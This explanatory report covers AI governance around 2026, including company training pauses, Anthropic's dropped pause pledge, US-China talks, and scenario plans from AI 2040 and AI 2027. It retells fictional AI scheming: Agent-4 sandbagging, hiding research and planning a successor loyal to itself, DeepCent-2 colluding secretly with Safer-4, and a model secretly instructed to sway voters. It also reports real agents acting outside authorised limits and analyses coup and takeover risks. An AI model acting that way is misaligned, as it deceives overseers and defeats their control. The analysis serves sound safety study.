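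The inquiry could make METR's knowledge more influential, because officials with legal powers could use it. It could also make companies more reluctant to let evaluators in, if what they see might later reach the FTC. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' calls for regulation as a way to lock out competitors, so he may be investigating safety failures while doubting the case for a coordinated slowdown.

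Congress had taken no comparable action against a training run by early December. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, Axios reported. Some lawmakers had been working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill since at least August, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. An inquiry can embarrass a company or force it to produce documents, but Congress would generally have to pass a law to give officials a new power to halt training.

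Trump's main addition to the executive branch was the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that he created on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth, and Ferguson is one of three vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due at the start of February 2027 if the period began on 4 October. It is considering whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents.

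Clayton has intervened at least once, after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. He said officials immediately told the company to help those affected, repair its systems and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He did not say that he had asked Anthropic to stop training. He holds developers responsible for what their agents do, but says he does not want to hold back development.

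At its first meeting, the group set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also arranged for the president's science advisers under David Sacks to study AI risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and co-author of the AI bill before Congress, objected that the group lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. For now the group advises Trump, who decides what to do with its advice.

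### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later Trump met President Xi Jinping, and their governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

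It is unclear whether a formal session took place on time. In November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the United States had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue". But he described much of the dialogue as still to come, including exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

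Trump and Xi met again in China that month. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in writing. The article does not mention a formal session of the dialogue.

Neither leader had agreed to slow frontier training, so the talks put no limits on developers in either country. An incident channel could still help in a crisis by letting one government warn the other that a rogue agent, not a state, was behind an attack. A joint slowdown like the one *AI 2040* recommends would need much more, starting with a way for each side to check what the other was training.

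### Self-restraint or a response to failure

In 2026, AI companies stopped profitable work that no law required them to stop. This may show that they can restrain themselves, or they may have acted only when public failures left them little choice. The order of events helps to distinguish between these explanations.

| Company decision | What came before it | What it delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public, April | Its own concerns about the model's cyber capabilities | A public release |
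| OpenAI halts risky research jobs, July | Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack | Frontier research, for differing periods |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments, summer | Incidents in its own and AISI's evaluations | Some reinforcement learning, for several weeks |
| OpenAI slows Astra, August | Its own evaluations, three weeks after the attack became public | Parts of development and release, for several weeks |
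| OpenAI pauses training again, September | A new escape, and disclosures about government websites | Its most capable models, for less than two weeks |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests | A release planned for October |

Anthropic's decision on Mythos is the best evidence for self-restraint, because it came months before the summer's disclosures. Around the same time, according to Gizmodo, the company began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and let this work take priority over research where necessary. Anthropic gave up revenue and staff time in response to a danger it had identified itself, but it did not stop training more capable models.

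OpenAI's decision to slow Astra is harder to interpret. The company was following a framework it had written in advance, and it acted on a test result that outsiders might never have seen. But it had just suffered the most damaging security failure in its history, and it and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Another attack could have frightened investors, but so could a long delay. There is no way to know whether OpenAI would have slowed Astra if the same test result had arrived in June.

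All the known pauses in training followed incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their authorised limits. OpenAI's missed warnings count especially against the hopeful reading, because the company could have acted before the attack but did not. However, OpenAI could have kept more of its training going in August, and neither the White House nor the FTC had told it to stop, so at least part of that pause appears to have been voluntary.

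The evidence suggests that companies will accept delays of a few weeks when a danger appears in their own systems, and that they are more willing to delay a release than to stop training. There is much weaker evidence about whether they would accept a longer halt. OpenAI and Anthropic faced problems they thought better security and monitoring could fix, and each resumed once it judged the fixes good enough. Neither has yet had to decide whether to remain paused for months while a competitor kept training.

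## Scenarios in which a leading company decides

A company several months ahead of its rivals could pause for longer than OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 if its managers were willing to give up part of that lead. In some scenarios, this lead provides the only extra time for safety work because no government has secured more, so the company's leaders decide how much of it to use.

### Political will and the time it buys

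*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by the political will they need, meaning the sacrifices and delays that people in power will accept to reduce the risk from AI. As political will falls, there is less time for safety work, and influence moves from governments to companies and finally to a few employees.

| Greenblatt's plan | Time for safety work | Who holds influence |
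|---|---|---|
| A | About ten years | Governments that cooperate internationally |
| B | One to three years | The US government, which secures the time |
| C | Two to nine months | The heads of the leading company |
| D | Almost none | Company heads, and a small internal team with limited compute |
| E | None | Company heads, with almost nobody working on the risk |

Under Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company uses its lead to research misalignment and then hands further work over to its AI systems. He expects this handoff to be fast and possibly "janky". Under his Plan D, the company keeps racing while a small team uses its share of compute to have the AI systems do safety research and to prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. The team can choose its own research and try to persuade managers to act on the results, but it cannot veto a training run.

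Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into his Plans C and D, even though he estimates that the risk of takeover rises from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. His advice makes sense if governments are unlikely to adopt the safer plans, since company staff and managers could then do more good by improving a bad situation than by preparing for a better one. It does not mean that he thinks a company ought to decide. He later co-wrote *AI 2040*, which recommends an international agreement and labels its plans with the same letters. Its Plans C and D are close to his, but its Plan B is to sabotage China's AI programme.

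### Burning the lead in AI 2040's Plan C

The plans in *AI 2040* diverge in 2029, when a new American president has to choose a policy. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) retells the alternatives to Plan A. In Plan C, "Burn the Lead", the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to company heads, China and other governments. The talks fail because China insists on verifying American compliance itself, and the United States will not let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

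In a scenario from *AI 2040*, the leading American company reluctantly pauses when AI research is almost fully automated. Its competitors catch up and China narrows the gap. The companies then tell the president that they can devote 20 per cent of their compute to safety research and still move comfortably faster than China. They resume using AI to build better AI. For what happens next, *AI 2040* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

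The president has more formal authority than anyone else in this story, but the leading company decides when to pause, and the companies jointly decide when to resume. No rule restrains the leader's domestic competitors during the pause. The companies resume because they are losing ground, not because of any safety result. The 20 per cent they offer measures effort, so they could deliver it in full without solving any of the problems that made the leader pause.

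The delay under Plan C is also short. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated the time between the automation of coding and the arrival of AI capable of taking over under each plan. His median is about one year for the race in Plan D and about 1.1 years for Plan C, so the company's sacrifice adds little more than a month. A variant called C+, in which domestic regulation slows the American companies, takes about 1.5 years, and Plan A takes about six. Lifland says he has little confidence in the exact figures, but the gap between Plan A and the rest is large enough to remain even if the figures are substantially wrong.

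*AI 2040* calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because the safety teams would be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. Kokotajlo gives fuller reasons in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A misaligned system that understands its situation could hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so engineers could not rely on tests to judge when their safety work was finished. He also expects that developers would need to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart training with a different design. He adds that safe systems might take longer to build.

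*AI 2040* gives estimates of the risk of misaligned takeover under Plan C that range from about 20 per cent (Greenblatt) to about 70 per cent (Larsen and Kokotajlo). The risk depends heavily on how much AI systems can speed up safety research. Kokotajlo accepts that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed might solve alignment in a few years. A company with only a few months would need them to be faster still, and would have to know it could trust them before alignment was solved. In an earlier interview, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a last-minute pause by the developers was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

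Plan C is weaker evidence than Plan A about how events might unfold. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one author said he had written the alternative plans in less detail and left their endings ambiguous. The story identifies a weakness in the plan, that nothing stops competitors from advancing during the pause, but does not explore whether a more determined company or president could have fixed it.

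### The race in AI 2040's Plan D

In Plan D, the president promises "light-touch" regulation and has no China policy beyond reaching superintelligence first. The companies automate AI research and race one another through the intelligence explosion, calling this "responsible scaling". They publish long documents about their models and brief officials and outside auditors, who have no power to stop them.

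In Hamamoto's account, AI research runs at 5 times today's speed in early 2030, 25 times by mid-2030 and 10,000 times in early 2031, when superintelligence arrives. *AI 2040* then refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027*.

The president's choice leaves each company head to decide how much to devote to safety. Plan D requires only 1 per cent of resources, and anything less counts as Plan E, which is worse. In Lifland's comparison, the race lasts a year and includes 200 researcher-years of safety work, or roughly 200 people working throughout. Plan A has a million researcher-years and about 200,000 times as much compute for safety as the race.

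The plan that gives company heads the most freedom at the start also risks all three kinds of catastrophe, so they might not keep that power. *AI 2040* expects them to lose control of their systems if development runs at close to full speed, though one of its six authors is less sure. Even if the systems stayed obedient, a chief executive or president might attempt a coup, and other countries might go to war once they realised what the American companies were about to do.

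These scenarios can come about without anyone choosing to race. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on *AI 2040*, told Axios that the world was already on course for a "really scary status quo". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the world was on Plan D before Anthropic's Mythos model and mostly still is. All five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely of their plans.

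### Spending half of a six-month lead

Suppose that on 1 January a company has a model that its nearest rival is expected to match on 1 July. The company stops improving its models until 1 April and uses the time for safety research. Its remaining lead depends on what the rival does in those months. The table measures that lead in months of progress at the rival's expected pace.

| What the rival does | Calculation | Position on 1 April |
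|---|---|---|
| Continues at the expected pace | 6 − 3 | 3 months ahead |
| Works 50 per cent faster than expected | 6 − 4.5 | 1.5 months ahead |
| Copies techniques that save it two months | 6 − 3 − 2 | 1 month ahead |
| Steals the model on 1 February | 0 − 2 | 2 months behind |

Theft is the worst case because it wipes out the lead at once, and each further day of the pause then puts the company further behind. This holds only if the thief has enough compute and skilled staff to build on what it took, which might not be true. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues describe a scenario in which the leader's rivals are three to nine months behind and China steals one of the leader's models. Kokotajlo considers such a theft "quite plausible" in reality, so good security is part of what lets a company pause without falling behind.

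Copying is slower and partly under the leader's control. A rival can copy the leader by training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation, or by hiring people who know the leader's methods. If the leader stops improving its models, rivals have nothing newer to copy. AI Futures Project argued in August 2026 that slowing American developers would therefore slow Chinese ones too.

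The company would not know on 1 January which row of the table described its situation. If it wanted to stay at least a month ahead of a rival that copied two months of work and moved 50 per cent faster, it could pause for only two months (6 − 2 − 3 = 1). A cautious manager would therefore plan a shorter pause than the lead appears to allow, and would want to end it early at any sign that the rival was speeding up.

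Each month of lead also matters more during an intelligence explosion. In Plan D's timetable, six months separate a system that makes AI research 5 times faster from one that makes it 25 times faster. A leader that kept going could have the second system by the time its rival had the first. Pausing then would mean giving up that advantage, just when safety work is most urgent.

If a government made every domestic company pause together, as in the C+ variant, only foreign developers could gain on the leader. One of AI Futures Project's tentative proposals of August 2026 would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

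### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by quevivasbien, presents a formal model of AI developers in which safety tends to be higher when one developer has an overwhelming advantage, because it can spend less on staying ahead. If that is right, a leading company that pauses gradually loses the advantage that made pausing feasible. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* imagines a crisis in which a president asks the companies whether they can slow down. Some reply that they have no good plan for it, especially as competitors might undercut them.

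The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out in advance the protections that each level of AI capability would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that commitment. The company now relies on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provision for outside review. Its main stated reason for the change was that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe. It argued that if others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*), and responsible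 developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow development without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If they are right, Greenblatt's Plan C is not really available, and a company that wants more time has to ask a government for it.

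The argument about who sets the pace is strongest for a company that is level with its rivals or behind them. A company with a long lead can stop for a while before anyone less careful overtakes it. Anthropic appears to recognise this. According to Transformer, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and the July 2026 version of its policy still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The weakness of such a condition is that when two companies are close, neither is far enough ahead to stop. The leader in the example above might also meet the condition in January, pause, and lose too much of its lead to meet it by March.

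In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will release models whenever it concludes from its own arguments that the benefits exceed the risks. But he credits the company for saying so openly, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking its commitments later or rewriting them just before a release.

Anthropic still paused some training that summer, but a pledge mattered most when a pause would be long and expensive. Rivals, employees and officials could have planned around a firm rule, but now they must guess what Anthropic's managers will decide under pressure.

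### The case for a careful AI project

The idea that a safety-minded company should be at the frontier is older than these scenarios. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later an Anthropic employee, made the case for it in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023). He thought a successful and careful project could do safety research on the most capable systems, set an example for the rest of the industry and support common standards. If it was ahead when the danger became acute, it could also use its lead to be cautious, which a company far behind could not do.

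Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* considers what a leading AI company might do, using an imaginary developer called Magma that wants to minimise the most extreme risks. It recommends that Magma scale its capabilities aggressively until AI makes software research more than about three times faster. During this period, Magma should spend most of its safety resources on preparation, which includes warning others about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building extreme security. After that point, it might automate its work safely, join a long coordinated pause, or choose "self-destruction", which means giving up its place at the frontier.

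Critics reply that such projects intensify the race. A reckless company would also follow Magma's advice to scale aggressively, and rivals respond to what Magma builds, whatever its reasons. A new frontier company draws in money and talent, and others learn from its successes what is possible. These critics would rather have a few more years before dangerous systems arrive than a somewhat more careful leader. The project's AI systems might be better at speeding up capabilities research than at research on alignment or cooperation, in which case its lead would improve safety less than it expected.

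Supporters can answer that if the other companies would have built similar AI at nearly the same time anyway, a careful project does little harm and at least puts a cautious developer among those at the frontier. This argument depends on how much the project speeds up the others, which is very hard to measure because nobody can observe the industry without it.

Anthropic is the closest real example, and its record only partly fits Karnofsky's argument. GovAI writes that frameworks like Anthropic's scaling policy have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which is the kind of influence on standards he hoped for. The record is less encouraging on whether a company would give up some of its lead, since Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because of the competition it had joined.

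Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* warns that Chinese developers could overtake American ones if the US government leaves gaps in its limits on their access to compute, and urges the United States not to squander its advantage. A wider American lead would give companies more time they could spend on safety. But a company that describes losing ground to China as a disaster will find it harder to persuade a president, or its own investors, that it should deliberately give up three months.

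## The oversight committee in AI 2027's slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company, OpenBrain, gives up its lead to make its AI systems safer, and the US government makes up the loss by giving it the compute of its American rivals. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. By then the overseers are a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, and nobody outside the committee can overrule them.

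### How the authors wrote the scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* in April 2025, working forward from the present. AI Futures Project considers the early part of the story better grounded than the rest. *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores up to the end of 2026. In the story, AI systems begin to transform AI research in 2027, and Kokotajlo and his coauthors thought progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than depicted.

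In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one offers specific hypotheses to think through. Small details, such as the size of a committee or the margin of a vote, are therefore weak predictions.

AI 2027's slowdown ending was written to reach a good outcome, but it is not meant as advice. Kokotajlo and Lifland found it harder to write than the race ending because they were trying to reach that outcome from a difficult starting point. They deny mixing prediction with recommendation to bring about the events they describe, and they hope the story does not come true.

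The committee first appears in October 2027, before the two endings diverge, so it is also part of the story that ends in human extinction, and its existence does not depend on this steering. Its vote to slow down, larger membership and fairly good behaviour all belong to the steered part of the story.

### A committee created by contract

In February 2027, OpenBrain shows government officials its newest model, Agent-2, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could still stop the company. AI 2027 describes Congress and the courts as too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president to do so. The White House can also do OpenBrain favours, such as cutting red tape or slowing its competitors. Apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials know the full extent of the model's abilities.

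Eight months later, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that a later model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, but the White House takes the decisive step of amending an existing defence contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, on which several officials sit alongside company leaders. Officials also consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but back off after employees protest. The staff have a say in who runs the company, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they do not keep the government out.

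Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their evidence is circumstantial. Agent-4 did better on some alignment tasks when random noise disrupted its workings, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also suggested that it was thinking about deception and takeover when it had no reason to. Other researchers and executives reply that this is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and monitoring.

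In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead the committee to vote 6–4 to slow down. One changed vote would have produced a tie. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, the executives and defence officials making the choice stand to lose a lot of power by slowing their research.

### Outside researchers and rival companies' compute

At first the committee leaves Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory through which its copies communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. It had only about ten experienced specialists with access to the work, so this increases its expertise fivefold.

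The enlarged team questions isolated copies of earlier versions of Agent-4 about their past research, and the copies, unable to coordinate a story, contradict one another. The team discovers that Agent-4 had been hiding its findings on how to read an AI system's internal workings, because it planned to use them to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down. The outside researchers have no seats on the committee, but their evidence settles a question on which the committee was almost evenly split.

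OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. To restore OpenBrain's advantage, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies closest behind it and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, about five times DeepCent's.

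The heads of those companies agree not to sue and accept token payments. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that taking the data centres without the company heads' consent would be a political and legal nightmare.

The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. The committee's orders override those of any individual leader. Members can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the most powerful models, so nobody can secretly ask a superintelligence for help against the others. These rules protect the members from one another, but people outside the committee have no vote and cannot read the logs.

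### The agreement with China

By December 2027 China wants both it and the United States to slow down. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but neither government is sure it could detect cheating, and they reach no agreement. In February the president consults the committee and chooses to seek victory over China instead of a compromise. OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4, by April.

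In the summer, the two governments sign a treaty written by their AI systems. China's model, DeepCent-2, secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray its government. They agree that Safer-4 will get the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 will get the rest, and they write a public peace treaty as cover. To enforce both the secret deal and the treaty, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, and chips that can run only AI systems that comply with the treaty. Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only the cover story.

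The Americans stay in control because Safer-4 is honest with them, but they have no independent way to confirm that it is. AI systems wrote most of the tests and arguments for its safety, and human researchers can no longer keep up. AI systems also conduct the most important negotiation in this ending. The resulting treaty limits the committee, because Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it.

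Around 2030, protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup and elections follow. Other countries then join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

### Who has lost influence by the end

The final AI system is loyal to the committee. The summary of *AI 2027* calls this outcome "OpenBrain Committee takeover", but says the committee uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world.

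| Who | Influence in 2027 | Influence by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Can demand documents and testimony | No control over the AI systems, though it could gain some if the committee split |
| Courts | Too slow to stop OpenBrain | No part in the main decisions |
| Rival American companies | Run projects a few months behind | No separate projects, but their heads sit on the committee |
| OpenBrain's staff | Protect the chief executive by protesting | Can barely follow the research |
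| China's government | Runs a project two months behind | Overthrown with the help of its own AI |
| Other countries | Demand a pause | Belong to a world government under American control |
| The American public | Pushes the committee towards a slowdown | Votes and receives a basic income, but does not choose who controls the AI |

The committee could have decided the 2028 presidential election, but it gives both main parties equal access to its AI, partly from idealism and partly because a member might have exposed any favoritism. The vice president's opponent argues that Congress should control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins easily.

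The candidates received the same help from AI, but the election was still not entirely fair. In May the government had released a smaller superhuman model to the public, with secret instructions to improve opinion of AI, the main issue in the election. Voters had been talking to that model for months.

### Whether the committee gives up its power

AI Futures Project does not expect the committee to keep this much power while leaving democratic politics mostly alone. People would eventually work out who controlled the AI systems and demand that democratic institutions take over. The committee would then have to surrender its power or use the AI to end democracy. If it ended democracy, it could probably rule indefinitely.

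In AI 2027, the committee could plausibly either keep power for itself or share it. A member who wanted to share power could warn Congress or the press about a plot. Congress could do little against a united committee with AI throughout the government and the army, but a divided committee could not use the AI for only one side. Power might then pass to Congress and eventually back to the public.

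However, some members might want to rule. Others might have broken the law on their way to power and fear what a superintelligent investigator would find. The AI could also offer them a plan for taking control with almost no risk of failure, perhaps one that kept elections but manipulated voters. According to AI 2027, the members would probably have fought the main power struggle in 2028, out of public view, because the AI could foresee all this.

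### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three dangers that all apply to OpenBrain: secret loyalties, exclusive access, and AI that replaces people who could refuse orders.

In the AI Futures Project's account, soldiers can no longer stop a coup by refusing orders once a robot army becomes stronger than the human one. A president could also replace officials with loyal AI systems and use the whole executive branch for his own political ends. But robots take time to build, and when the superintelligence is released to the public in May 2028, the robot army is better equipped than human armies but much smaller. If soldiers refused orders then, it might still have some effect.

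If the Spec tells the AI to obey the chief executive, he could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. AI 2027 says this would probably be legal, so even an AI trained to follow the law might do it. Such a scheme is difficult with Safer-1 because people can check its reasoning for secret loyalties as well as misalignment. This protection weakens with Safer-3, because humans can no longer follow its reasoning and need Safer-2's help to check it.

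Exclusive access to the best AI could matter before the robots are ready, since political strategy and hacking need only computers. Someone who controlled that AI could deny its advice to opponents or give them subtly bad advice. OpenBrain's committee has this access from the beginning, and only its shared logs stop one member from using it against the rest.

### Safeguards and objections

Forethought recommends that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy critical systems from multiple independent providers. *AI 2027* adds that developers could train military AI to obey the law, or to stay out of a constitutional crisis if the law is unclear.

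OpenBrain's committee adopts some of these ideas. Under the Spec, the AI must not help with unapproved changes to its successors' goals, and the shared logs limit what members can do alone. But the merger that gives OpenBrain enough compute to pause also leaves the United States with only one frontier developer. The government therefore could not buy its most advanced systems from independent providers.

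The safeguards also restrict the people who would have to adopt them. AI 2027 expects many powerful people to support the safeguards, if only because they fear someone else's coup, but it is uncertain which side would win.

One objection is that control over AI need not lead to a coup. AI Futures Project itself points out that if engineers can make an AI loyal to a person, they can very likely make it loyal to the law, though this only helps if whoever writes the Spec wants that. A coup also requires plotters to trust one another. In the story, some committee members dream of ruling the world but hold back because their allies, or the AI, might betray them.

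A LessWrong reader discussing Forethought's report questioned whether human coups and AI takeovers are separate dangers. Someone attempting a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it, which would make a takeover easier for a misaligned system. If so, a coup is more dangerous for the plotter than it looks, but the danger will deter only those who take misalignment seriously. The reader added that if the coup succeeded and the AI handed the country to the plotter, that would suggest alignment was working.

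### The luck the ending needs

Even people who share the concerns in AI 2027 think this ending depends on too much luck. Agent-4 could foresee that the committee might shut it down, and could copy itself elsewhere first. Political leaders are used to managing people, so they might supervise a deceptive AI more closely when they need a different kind of system. A country that went back to a weaker model might lose the AI race. If developers keep the designs whose reasoning looks safe, they may be selecting for systems that hide their reasoning.

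A scenario can be unlikely even if each of its steps is fairly likely. Suppose six things have to go right: researchers catch Agent-4, the committee votes to slow down, rival companies cooperate, the new alignment method works, China does not start a war, and the committee shows restraint. If each had a 70 per cent chance and none affected the others, the chance of all six would be about 12 per cent (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). These figures are illustrative, and the chance that humans keep control could be higher, because other routes could also lead there.

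Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4, so the slowdown ending depends on luck even before the two endings diverge. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the ending's technical assumptions are optimistic and calls it a best guess at how people could "successfully muddle through". It says this would take luck, rude awakenings and "virtuous people winning power struggles", among other things.

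AI 2027 says that many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. It asks the companies to write out their own path to success, even in ten pages. This does not make the slowdown ending more likely, but the request is reasonable because a company with a better plan could show where that plan needs less luck.

### How the scenario has compared with events

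*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that, on the things that could be measured, progress in the scenario's first year had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario creates the committee in October 2027, 30 months after its publication. At a constant 65 per cent of the predicted pace, those 30 months would become about 46, which would move the committee's creation to early 2029.

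The pace is unlikely to stay constant, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and that effect is hard to measure. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high. It made that estimate before METR published a study suggesting that AI tools were slowing programmers down. Other measures have moved faster. One of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenues were ahead of the scenario.

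The slowdown ending depends most on the assumption that its AI is aligned, which nobody can yet check. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that "aligned" remains a claim rather than a measurement until something goes seriously wrong. OpenBrain's committee has the same problem with Safer-4, at a point when a mistake would do far more harm.

The United States had nothing like the Oversight Committee by early December 2026. The committees that companies promised under the White House Accord consist of independent directors and have no seats for government officials. The committee in AI 2027 does not form until late 2027, so its absence in 2026 is no evidence against the scenario. The White House in the story also needs only to amend a contract, which a real administration could do without waiting for Congress.

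## Scenarios with one national or international AI project

In *AI 2027*, a single American developer emerges late in the scenario, when the president gives OpenBrain its rivals' compute during a crisis. Other strategists start with a merged project and ask who should own it. Their answers include the US government, a group of allied countries and shareholders around the world.

### Reasons to merge frontier work

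Security is a common argument for merging. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says private American labs may be close to superintelligence, but that their research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any mental work.

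A single project might also find it easier to stop. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because less careful competitors might carry on. A single national project could set one danger threshold for the whole country, and no domestic competitor could continue past it, though foreign ones still could.

Countries other than the United States and China have a different reason to want a joint project. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. It predicts that mid-sized economies will be unable to build frontier models alone, and so will have to either depend on others' systems or fall behind.

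Events in June 2026 showed that Europe depended on others for access to frontier AI. On 2 June, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, which provides access to a model with advanced cyber skills, to European organisations including the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Access is Not Safety* (Wan, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that Europe lost its access the same month. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that a US directive of 12 June forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide within hours. Japanese and Canadian delegations to that month's G7 summit called the shutdown a security gap.

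*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that a few actors increasingly decide who may use frontier models, on terms others cannot see. Wan and colleagues favour a multinational partnership. Its co-owners might at least have a vote, whereas a customer can lose access overnight.

The table compares four designs, one of which leaves the private companies in place.

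| Design | Who owns it | Who votes | Who can stop it | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040*'s Plan B | A merged American project | Nobody; the president has final control | The president | Countries that join the US coalition |
| Centralised project with checks | The US government | A board of technical experts, on safety | Any technical employee for a short time; the board or president for longer | The project's own staff, for uses the board approves |
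| "Intelsat for AGI" | Member countries and investors | Member countries, by share | The United States by vote; other founders through kill switches | Members, with restricted access for other cooperative countries |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, where their shares carry votes | Company boards and governments | Customers, within government rules |

### A US project under the president

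In Hamamoto's summary of *AI 2040*'s Plan B, the president announces an American-led coalition. Countries that "join us and play by the rules" get frontier AI and a share of the benefits, while the others become adversaries. The government merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the major American labs into one project under the president's ultimate control.

Other countries ask how they can check that the United States is following its own rules, but they get no satisfactory answer because Washington refuses foreign inspections, as it does in Plan C. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this refusal is why the United States and China don't reach a deal in the story. A president could choose Plan B from the start or fall back on it after talks had failed.

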